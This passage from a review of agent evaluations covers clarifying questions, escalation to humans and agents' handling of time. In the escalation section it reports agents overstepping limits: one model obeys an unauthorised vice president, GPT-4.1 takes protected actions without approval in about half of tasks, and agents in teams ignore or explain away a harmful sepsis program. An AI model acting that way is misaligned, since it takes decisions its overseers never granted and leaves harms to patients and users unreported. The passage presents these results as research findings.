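| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as clarifying it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within the first few actions but can wait until about halfway to ask about inputs.

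The advice about goals is sensible, but it rests on a small sample. The MCP-Atlas goal results come from 18 model-task pairs, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of only five pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about the goal remained useful even at 90%. This may be because an agent can still rewrite code before submitting it, whereas MCP-Atlas tasks are short and the first choice of tools largely decides the result. The claim that inputs can wait rests mainly on SWE-Bench Pro, since the gain at 30% and 50% on MCP-Atlas is only three points. The results for context come from too few tasks to interpret, and on TheAgentCompany agents did so badly even with full information that timing could make little difference.

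In Gulati and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro results, every late answer about a goal, input or constraint beat no answer. This contradicts their statement that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

They also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 300 runs on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had recorded rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on tasks from the same benchmark. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates are very different, so how often a model asks is not fixed.

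These timing results are in tension with HiL-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 could identify few gaps before it had explored the database. An agent cannot ask early about a gap it has not yet found. It can confirm the goal at the start, but it has to raise other questions as they come up, preferably before taking a step that depends on the answer.

### When a default is better than a question

It is often better to make a sensible assumption than to interrupt someone. Let p be the chance that the agent's default is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong default, and c the cost of asking. If the person knows the answer, the agent should ask when

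p × L > c.

If a wrong header colour takes one minute to fix and an interruption takes up five, the agent should choose a colour without asking, even if its choice is certain to be wrong. If granting the wrong payroll access would take 1,000 minutes to investigate and undo, the agent should ask even if the risk of a mistake is only 1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) builds on a similar idea by having the agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and improve its use of tools.

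LHAW provides some support for letting agents use defaults instead of asking. On the benign variants from MCP-Atlas, the five models succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without asking. This is partly circular, since a variant counts as benign only if agents guessed correctly in the trials, but it confirms that many omissions do no harm. HiL-Bench can't test whether agents recognise when a default is enough, because it excludes every gap that a reasonable default would fill. It penalises irrelevant questions but never rewards an agent for correctly deciding to assume something.

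Neither benchmark realistically accounts for how serious a mistake is. Ask-F1 gives a missed header colour the same weight as a missed access level, and Pu and colleagues leave it to future work to weigh a question's value against the burden of asking it. The original checks can also be stricter than a real user. Someone who forgot to specify sky blue might be happy with another blue, but the agent would still fail. An agent could reduce the risk from a wrong default by clearly stating the default in its final message so that the user can correct it, but neither benchmark gives credit for that.

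## Do agents hand decisions to a human when they should?

Agents often make decisions they should hand to a human, and how readily they escalate varies greatly between models. Most direct tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Sometimes a rule requires the agent to escalate. In the payroll request, the agent must pass the case to a human if the employee's role is missing from the policy list. It must do this however confident it is, because the bank has not given it the authority to decide. The dismissal task in HANDBOOK.md also requires escalation by rule, and GPT-5.5 failed it by carrying out an order from a vice president who lacked the authority to decide.

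Other escalations depend on judgement. Suppose the role is on the list, but the employee's reason for wanting access doesn't fit her job, and no rule covers the mismatch. The agent has to estimate how likely it is to decide correctly, and weigh the harm from a mistake against the trouble of interrupting someone.

### Missed and needless escalations

An agent misses an escalation when it keeps a case it should have handed over, and escalates needlessly when it hands over a case it should have settled itself. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose 10 of 100 requests need a human. An agent that never escalates is right about 90 of them, and so is an agent that escalates those 10 plus 10 others. But the first agent leaves ten cases without the review they needed, while the second interrupts someone ten times unnecessarily.

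A benchmark has to report two rates. The missed-escalation rate is the share of cases needing a human that the agent did not hand over, and the needless-escalation rate is the share of all other cases that it did hand over. Some researchers report precision and recall instead, as HiL-Bench does for clarifying questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent that sorts and routes customers' cases.

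### When escalation is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply to escalation by judgement the same comparison of costs that tells an agent when to ask a question, and turn it into a threshold. Let p now be the chance that the agent's decision is right, E the cost of a wrong decision and H the cost of the human's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E and escalating costs H, so the agent should escalate when

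p < 1 − H/E.

If the human's time costs 10 and an error costs 100, the agent should act alone when its probability of being right is above 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. At 95%, the expected cost of acting is 5, which is less than the 10 for escalating, so it should act. At 80%, the expected cost of acting is 20, so it should escalate.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it estimates an 80% chance. An overconfident agent that adds 0.1 to every estimate will act whenever its true chance is at least 0.8. If its true chance is 0.82, it estimates 0.92 and acts, at an expected cost of 18 instead of the 10 for handing over. An underconfident agent that subtracts 0.1 hands over every decision unless its true chance is 1. If its true chance is 0.98, it hands over at a cost of 10, when acting would have had an expected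 cost of 2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

They also assume that the human always decides correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and the same algebra applies to a person. If the helper is right with probability q, escalating costs H + (1 − q) × E, and once the agent has finished its own work, the threshold becomes

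p < q − H/E.

With a human who is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

### How eight models decided

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what thresholds models use by having them predict recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

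Such an experiment is difficult mainly because nobody can see how likely a model thinks it is to be right, so the researchers supplied a figure. In a typical prompt, they told the model that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a line fitted to its results crosses 50% escalation.

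| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

All eight models escalated less as the supplied accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. Under the cost rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as an interruption, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about eleven times as much. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the smaller GPT-5 model was more cautious than the larger one. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts gave no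 costs. But a company that swapped one model for another could see its staff's workload change sharply even if it kept the same instructions.

The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and measured how often each model escalated. They inferred the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by finding which supplied figure had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

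GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loans and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Overconfident models did not always escalate less, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but escalated more than most. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model reacts to its own belief about its accuracy exactly as it does to a figure in the prompt.

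Next, the researchers tried to move two models towards a stated threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then measured how often each model made the choice this rule recommends.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
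| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without being told the costs improved Qwen's predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted on its own too often.

Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But when the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model made up its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. At the four-to-one cost ratio, this fell to between 48% and 68%. The model had learned to apply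 the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, and an agent handling a payroll request isn't given that figure.

### Missed escalations in simulated healthcare

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested whether agents notice for themselves that a case has become one for a human. In October, they published 400 short episodes in which an agent updates a clinical note, answers a question from supplied evidence, replies to a patient or routes a call to a nurse. They wrote 40 base scenarios by hand, gave each two wordings, and made five variants of every wording:

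- **Clean:** the information is complete and consistent.
- **Missing:** a fact that the decision depends on is gone.
- **Stale:** an outdated summary appears prominently after the update that replaced it.
- **Conflict:** two sources contradict each other, or a patient plays down findings that are objectively worrying.
- **Late risk:** a warning sign arrives after the request.

The agent must answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate, and the right choice depends on the variant. For example, it should answer a routine request to refill a thyroid medicine. If the dose is missing, it should ask for it. If a later message reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone, it should escalate.

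Zheng and colleagues tested five open models that are small by current standards, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. They ran each model with a neutral prompt and, separately, with a prompt containing a checklist. The checklist included instructions to look for missing, stale and conflicting information and for signs of risk, and a warning that a missed escalation does more harm than a needless one. The results below cover the 320 test episodes, 100 of which required escalation. The accuracy figures are from the checklist runs.

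| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, conflict | Missed escalations, neutral prompt | Missed escalations, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 48% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 36% | 48% |

A single accuracy figure can hide a failure to escalate. With the neutral prompt, the smallest Qwen model escalated in only 2 of the 100 episodes that called for it. It never escalated in the other 220, so it was still right about whether to escalate in 222 of 320 episodes, or 69%. Its 91% accuracy on clean cases didn't reveal the problem either.

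The models often recognised the danger and then chose too weak a response. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that required escalation, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 29%. In one episode, someone asked for more potassium for a patient because a morning result was low, but a newer result was high and came with a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma-3-4B identified the danger in its stated reason but abstained, with 95% confidence. Abstaining avoids harmful advice but doesn't alert a clinician to the contradiction.

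Stated confidence was a poor signal for when to escalate. The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision came with lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.77 with the checklist. The researchers also tuned a rule that escalated whenever confidence fell below a threshold, but the best threshold changed none of the models' decisions.

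The checklist helped two of the Qwen models but raised Gemma-3-4B's missed escalations from 36% to 48%. The checklist's warning to be careful didn't specify whether to ask for clarification or escalate, and it led Gemma to ask in cases where it had previously escalated.

Zheng and colleagues also wrote a small program that could overrule the agent. It searched the episode for phrases that suggest conflict, missing information or danger, combined these signs with the model's stated confidence into a score, and escalated if the score was high enough. This cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but caused needless escalations in 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't require one. Leaving out the stated confidence didn't worsen the results for any model. The program improved every model's score when a missed escalation counted five times as much as a needless one, but lowered two models'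 scores when the two counted equally.

The program was also brittle. It recognised all ten of its danger phrases but none of ten paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". It also raised a false alarm when it found "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number".

One researcher decided the right action for each episode, and no clinician reviewed the labels. In 20 of the 100 episodes that called for escalation, the scoring policy also accepted another action, so some of the misses are defensible. This matters most for Qwen3.5-9B, which missed only 32 escalations. The 320 test episodes also come from only 32 scenarios. The smaller models' failures are too large for these problems to explain, but the audit included no leading commercial model.

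### Does involving a human improve the result?

Escalation is useful only if the human's involvement improves the outcome. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, most of them adapted from existing benchmarks such as τ²-Bench. A simulated human could clarify the request, give feedback on the agent's work, or exercise control by approving, vetoing or taking over an action. Control is the closest of these to escalation.

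The researchers ran each task with the agent alone and again with a human as an equal partner. Working with a human raised the task completion rate by 8.4 percentage points, averaged over five models and six domains. The benefit was uneven, as the results for two of the models show.

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with human | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
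| Research (30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Bargaining (27) | 7.4% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Coding (115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Retail (94) | 34.0% | 42.6% | 25.5% | 39.4% |
| Telecom (100) | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Airline (31) | 16.1% | 9.7% | 12.9% | 6.5% |

The airline losses come to two tasks for each model and could be chance. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, gained nothing from the human, probably because it could not use the help. In the customer-service tasks, the human has facts that the agent needs, so an agent working alone starts with less information. The gains therefore reflect access to those facts as well as good decisions about when to involve someone.

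A subset of 35 tasks comes closer to escalation by rule, because the agent must not carry out certain protected actions without a human's approval. When GPT-4.1 could request approval, it avoided unauthorised actions in 97% to 100% of the tasks. When it could only ask questions or only receive feedback, the rate fell to 51% and 54% respectively. Without a way to request approval, it should have stopped, but it went ahead in about half of the tasks. The framework's software also routes and gates approval requests, so the high figures may partly reflect that software as well as the agent's judgement.

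Wu and colleagues also checked whether agents asked for authorisation needlessly. A language model acted as judge and gave each request 2 points if the action warranted it, 1 if it was borderline and 0 if the action was trivial. The researchers then divided the average by 2 to get a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 on the coding tasks, so the judge considered most of its requests unnecessary. The measure covers only requests that the agent made, so it doesn't detect cases where the agent should have asked but didn't.

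More human involvement sometimes made results worse. In another experiment with GPT-4.1 on coding and research, the simulated human volunteered relevant information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. With this change, 27 tasks that had failed under the equal partnership now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. A model judge attributed seven of the 13 new failures to help that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input. None of the information was misleading. Because each task ran only once per setting, some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

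The size of the benefit also depends partly on which language model plays the human. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 gained between 11.7 and 25 percentage points from the partnership with four different models in that role.

### When each agent leaves the problem to another

An agent in a team can also fail to raise a problem because it treats the problem as someone else's. In November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

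Teams chose less safely than single agents, and on the sepsis task the gap was largest for the most capable model. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs the model built alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so capability does not reliably predict the size of the gap.

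The researchers used another model to review the logs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to a colleague. Across the five models, the gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker on the news task.

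One remedy was an escalation rule that required every agent that came across a safety concern to report it to the manager, which would decide what to do. The rule did not close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because an agent that never tests the whole program has nothing to report. The most reliable remedy made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any agent's work, and had the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The study covers only Claude models, and because the manager was itself an agent, the results are indirect evidence about escalation to people. They do suggest that agents required to report problems should also be required to check for them.

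### After the handover

The tests above either end when the agent escalates or use a simulated human who responds at once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent working with real people. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled simple chats. Either the worker or a monitoring program could decide that a human should take over. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that other workers handled from the start.

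| How the chat reached a human | Change in duration | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The program detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | +19.1% | no significant change |
| The program detected a frustrated customer | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | +9.5% | −0.52 |

Handovers of frustrated customers tended to come late in the chat. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and more customers had to contact the company again about the same issue. Customers who become frustrated may be harder to satisfy anyway, so the matched comparison can't prove that lateness caused the poor results. Still, a benchmark that only records whether the agent escalated would score an early handover the same as one that came too late to help.

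The three escalation benchmarks also do not score the handover message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original request word for word, what the agent has done and tried, enough of the current state to resume the work, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. A program could check that these parts are present, but not whether they are true or whether the reader would understand the case. In the airline run described earlier, GPT-5 transferred a customer with a summary that gave her the wrong membership status. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce all sell agents that pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but their documentation describes no test of whether the person receiving it understands the case.

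The benchmarks also don't measure how escalation tires the person handling it over weeks of work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and adds that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

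Fatigue undermines the cost rule, which treats the human's time and accuracy as fixed. If a tired reviewer approves whatever the agent proposes, the reviewer is right as often as the agent, so q equals p. Escalating then costs 10 and prevents no errors. Needless escalations can therefore make necessary ones less effective by tiring the reviewer. Measuring the size of this effect would require following the same people through many requests.

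## Do agents keep track of time and the order of events?

Agents can usually find out what time it is, and recent reasoning models can sort a list of familiar events without a mistake. They more often fail to act on what they know about time. In one test from November 2026, agents noted that an appointment had passed and then advised the user to prepare for it.

The access request involves time in three ways. First, the agent has to put events in order. If the ticket shows that someone granted payroll access on Monday at 16:00 and the manager approved it on Tuesday at 09:00, the agent has to see that the approval came too late. Second, the agent has to notice when an approval given in advance has expired, for example if it ran out on 30 June and the agent reads it on 3 July. Third, the agent has to wait for a reply. If it asks for approval on Monday and the manager replies on Tuesday, it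 has to grant nothing in the meantime, notice the reply and then act on it.

Ordering here differs from respecting prerequisites, because the agent reviewing the ticket has to work out the order in which the steps really happened.

### Putting past events in order

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models can sort events whose dates they know. They first asked the model for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly, so that any later mistakes would be in the ordering. They then gave GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of twentieth-century events to sort, with 20 lists of each length.

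| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 |

Kendall's τ measures how nearly correct an order is:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A list of 20 events has 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 178 pairs were in the right order and 12 were reversed. GPT-4.1 got the broad sequence of these lists right but never the full order. In a ticket history, even one reversed pair causes trouble if the two events are the approval and the grant. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better when the events were mostly 50 to 200 years apart, sorting 20% of ten-event lists perfectly and none with 15 or more events.

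The researchers then switched to lists of US presidents, with between 2 and 43 names. GPT-4.1 again did worse on longer lists. It also left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials and added presidents who were not on the list in 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no mistakes at any length when it used extended thinking, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-5 was also perfect at medium and high reasoning effort, but at minimal effort it did about as badly as GPT-4.1, so the time spent reasoning mattered more than the model's generation.

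An agent reading a long ticket history usually has to pick out the relevant events before it can sort them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested this by asking models to list, in order, only the presidents who met a condition. The table shows how often each model selected exactly the right names in 100 trials.

| Model | First name starts with A, B or C | Born in Ohio or Virginia |
|---|---|---|
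| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 100 | 100 |

Most failures were errors in selecting items, not in sorting them. GPT-4.1 included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore in all its lists of presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, though neither was born in those states.

These results don't transfer directly to office work. The tests of reasoning used only presidents, and a model has probably memorised their full sequence. In the one reasoning trace that the researchers discuss, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms and crossed off the names that were not on its list. A model can't recite a ticket's history in this way. However, a ticket normally has a date beside each event, so the model doesn't have to remember the dates.

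The questions in the test closest to the late approval were about whether something was possible, such as whether a given president could have travelled by railway while in office. GPT-4.1 answered more than 90% of them correctly without extended reasoning. Checking whether one date falls before another is much easier for a model than building a complete timeline.

### When an older document arrives late

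Agents also learn about events in the wrong order. Suppose the manager approves the access on Tuesday and withdraws the approval on Wednesday, but a mail fault delays Tuesday's message until Thursday. An agent that assumes the last message to arrive describes the most recent event will record the approval as current.

*Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind in FEB-30, a benchmark for memory systems that store facts for agents between sessions. It consists of 30 sequences of documents in which a fact changes over time. After each document, a program compares the stored facts with a list of claims that the store should contain by then.

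In the out-of-order sequence, the memory system first receives a document dated 10 March 2025, in which a company has chosen a computing platform called ECS Fargate. The next document, dated 20 January, describes the company still comparing Fargate with two alternatives. The system should keep the March decision and add the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Replacing "chose Fargate" with "is evaluating three platforms" would treat outdated information as current. A third document, from May, reports how the chosen platform is performing.

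The score after each document is

coverage = expected claims found in the store / all expected claims,

with half credit for a partial match. The one system that Toma and colleagues examined closely averaged 48% on this sequence over eleven runs. That figure doesn't reveal whether the January document overwrote the decision or the system simply missed details. The system has a safeguard against overwriting: a document older than a stored fact's last update may confirm the fact but not change its wording. This protects the March decision, but it also stops the system from adding January's reasons to the same fact, which the test requires. A better rule would let an older document fill in background without changing the current status.

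Asking an agent questions doesn't reliably show whether its records are correct. In about a fifth of all the sequences, the stored facts passed and the agent's answers failed, or the reverse. A capable model can work out a correct answer from muddled notes, and an agent with good records can still answer wrongly if it fails to retrieve them.

There is little evidence on whether agents' records keep events in their true order. FEB-30 comes close to testing this because it inspects what the system has stored, but it checks whether claims are present, not whether their dates and order are right. The order checks in CRM-Agent-Bench cover the agent's own tool calls, which can be in the correct order even if the agent enters the wrong date for an approval. A final-state check can catch a wrong date if it includes that field. A more direct test would send an agent messages about dated events, some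 of them late, and calculate Kendall's τ between the timeline it writes and the true order.

### Is the information still valid?

A fact may have changed since the agent looked it up. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses "temporal blindness" to mean an agent's failure to account for the time that passes between messages. A temporally blind agent may rely on a stock price from an hour ago, or look up the radius of the Earth again because the conversation has been long.

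The TicToc dataset contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Some scenarios concern things that hardly change, such as published regulations. Others involve bookings or forecasts, which change now and then, or markets and auctions, which can change within seconds. In each conversation the agent has already called a tool, and the user's last question depends on the result. The researchers made three versions of every conversation that differed only in the delay before that question. They scaled the delay to the scenario, so a long delay in share trading is much shorter than a long delay in an archive.

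At least five people judged each version and chose whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases where the judges were confident. They scored each model by

alignment = ½ × (A + B),

where A is the share of cases needing a new call in which the model made one, and B is the share of the other cases in which it answered directly. An agent that always called the tool would score ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, and so would one that never did.

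Without timestamps, the models had no way of knowing how long the user had been away, and the best of 18 scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not the information had gone stale. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

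Reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models, possibly because they rarely considered timing when they reasoned. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect on any model. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped o3 and o4-mini but few others, while training on human choices produced large gains in small open models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The models were also judged against human preferences, which need not reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A bank might want its agent to repeat a role lookup before every grant, even if most people would consider a result from ten minutes ago recent enough.

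### Expired tokens and altered links

Software often puts an exact limit on how long a result stays valid. A service may issue a download link that works for 30 seconds, or a token (a string of characters that proves the agent has permission) that works for an hour. The agent must use these values in time and pass them on without changing a single character. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, test both requirements in 33 tasks. A value passes if

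issue time ≤ time of use < issue time + lifetime, and value used = value issued.

The tasks run on a simulated clock, so a slow network can't affect the result. In one task, the agent receives three download links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent has to start with the link that expires soonest. If it leaves the 10-second link until last, the link will have expired, because the other two downloads take 16 seconds. In another task, the link is too long for the tool's input field. If the agent pastes it in, the end is cut off and the service rejects the link. The solution is to store the link and pass a short reference to it.

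Wang and colleagues ran 38 models three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 77.8% of its runs. Newer models did not always improve on older ones: GPT-5 passed 71%, GPT-5.1 49% and GPT-5.2 75%. GPT-5.1's extra failures mostly involved altered or wrong values, not missed deadlines. On a task that required waiting after a service temporarily refused further requests, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored zero. Wang and colleagues attribute such reversals to capable models retrying too aggressively.

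The overall score is a weak measure of timekeeping because most tasks combine time limits with exact copying, and an agent may also fail because it lacks skill with web protocols. To address these failures, Wang and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software, rather than the model, store exact values, state their expiry times clearly and enforce the wait between retries.

### Advice for a day that has passed

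The conversation that produced advice about a past appointment comes from *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A user books an event such as a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes say to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. The user later returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. Only the date of this question differs between versions. On 5 May, the agent should help the user prepare, but a month later it should recognise that the date has passed and that there is no record of whether the user attended.

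Four of the five models showed their reasoning, and these four called a clock tool in 105 of 112 conversations resumed after the event. However, they still treated the event as upcoming in 42 of the 92 responses that the judge could clearly classify. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 responses and Qwen3.5-397B in 19 of 23, while Tencent's hy3 made it in 3 of 24 and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did.

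Models usually made this error after correctly stating that the event had passed. Su and colleagues collected 346 responses with visible reasoning from three versions of the test. In 342 of them, the model wrote that the event had passed, but in 116 of those it then treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, noted that 6 May was over and then told the user to copy down the appointment details and try again tomorrow. The notes included an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow", and the model appears to have applied those words to the new date.

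The researchers next gave the agents progressively more help. Each row of the table compares the same cases with and without one form of help. The last two columns count responses that treated the past event as upcoming.

| Help given | Cases | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading supplied before the answer | 124 | 73 | 32 |
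| Statement that the event date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

A plain statement of how the two dates compare eliminated the error. A program can produce this statement by subtracting one date from the other. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model to use elapsed time, likewise points out that ordinary code is more transparent and reliable for simple expiry and deadline checks. For the payroll request, the harness could label the approval "expired three days ago" instead of leaving the agent to compare the dates.

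Even after the statement, the agent used words associated with completion in 102 of 189 responses, though nothing in the records showed that the user had attended. A date can show that an appointment is over, but the agent still has to ask what happened. Some of the 102 responses may have used cautious phrases such as "if you have finished the check-up", since the program counted words without checking their meaning.

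The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and the tests included none of the leading American models. The vague question about "tonight" also encourages the agent to use the only plan in its notes. The study therefore shows that an agent can have the date and fail to use it, but not how common this is among the strongest agents.

### Acting when the moment comes

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something later, at a certain time or when a certain event occurs. It differs from recalling a fact on request. According to *TriggerBench* (2026), models could retrieve information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text when asked, but were much worse at acting on a cue that nobody pointed out.

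*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as making toast, and decides whether any postponed task is now due. Some tasks are due at a fixed time, such as taking asthma medicine at 21:00, and others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The test has 81 scored tasks and 74 decoys. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or change tasks during the week.

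The agent sees the clock, email and nine other sources of information only when it checks them. Similarly, in the payroll request, the manager's reply may sit in an inbox until the agent looks.

The score, F1, combines precision and recall for actions, as HiL-Bench's score does for questions. An agent that carried out 50 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 actions that were not due would score about 66%. The best result in the paper, 65.1%, came from a setup in which the agent could switch on a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources. A setup in which the agent kept a to-do list scored 62.8% and had the fewest wrong actions among the competitive setups.

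Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped agents handle updates and find hidden cues, but they also led to many wrong actions, and the score fell to 57.8%. Even with these reminders, agents completed only 15.8% of the tasks that required them to check a hidden source, and no other setup did better. The exact percentage means little because only 15 tasks have triggers of this kind and every run uses the same simulated week. Liu and Gabriel conclude that agents struggle more with judging when to act than with remembering, because agents that catch more due tasks also tend to act when nothing is due. Software that tracks pending tasks outside the model might reduce both kinds of error.

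### Waiting without giving up

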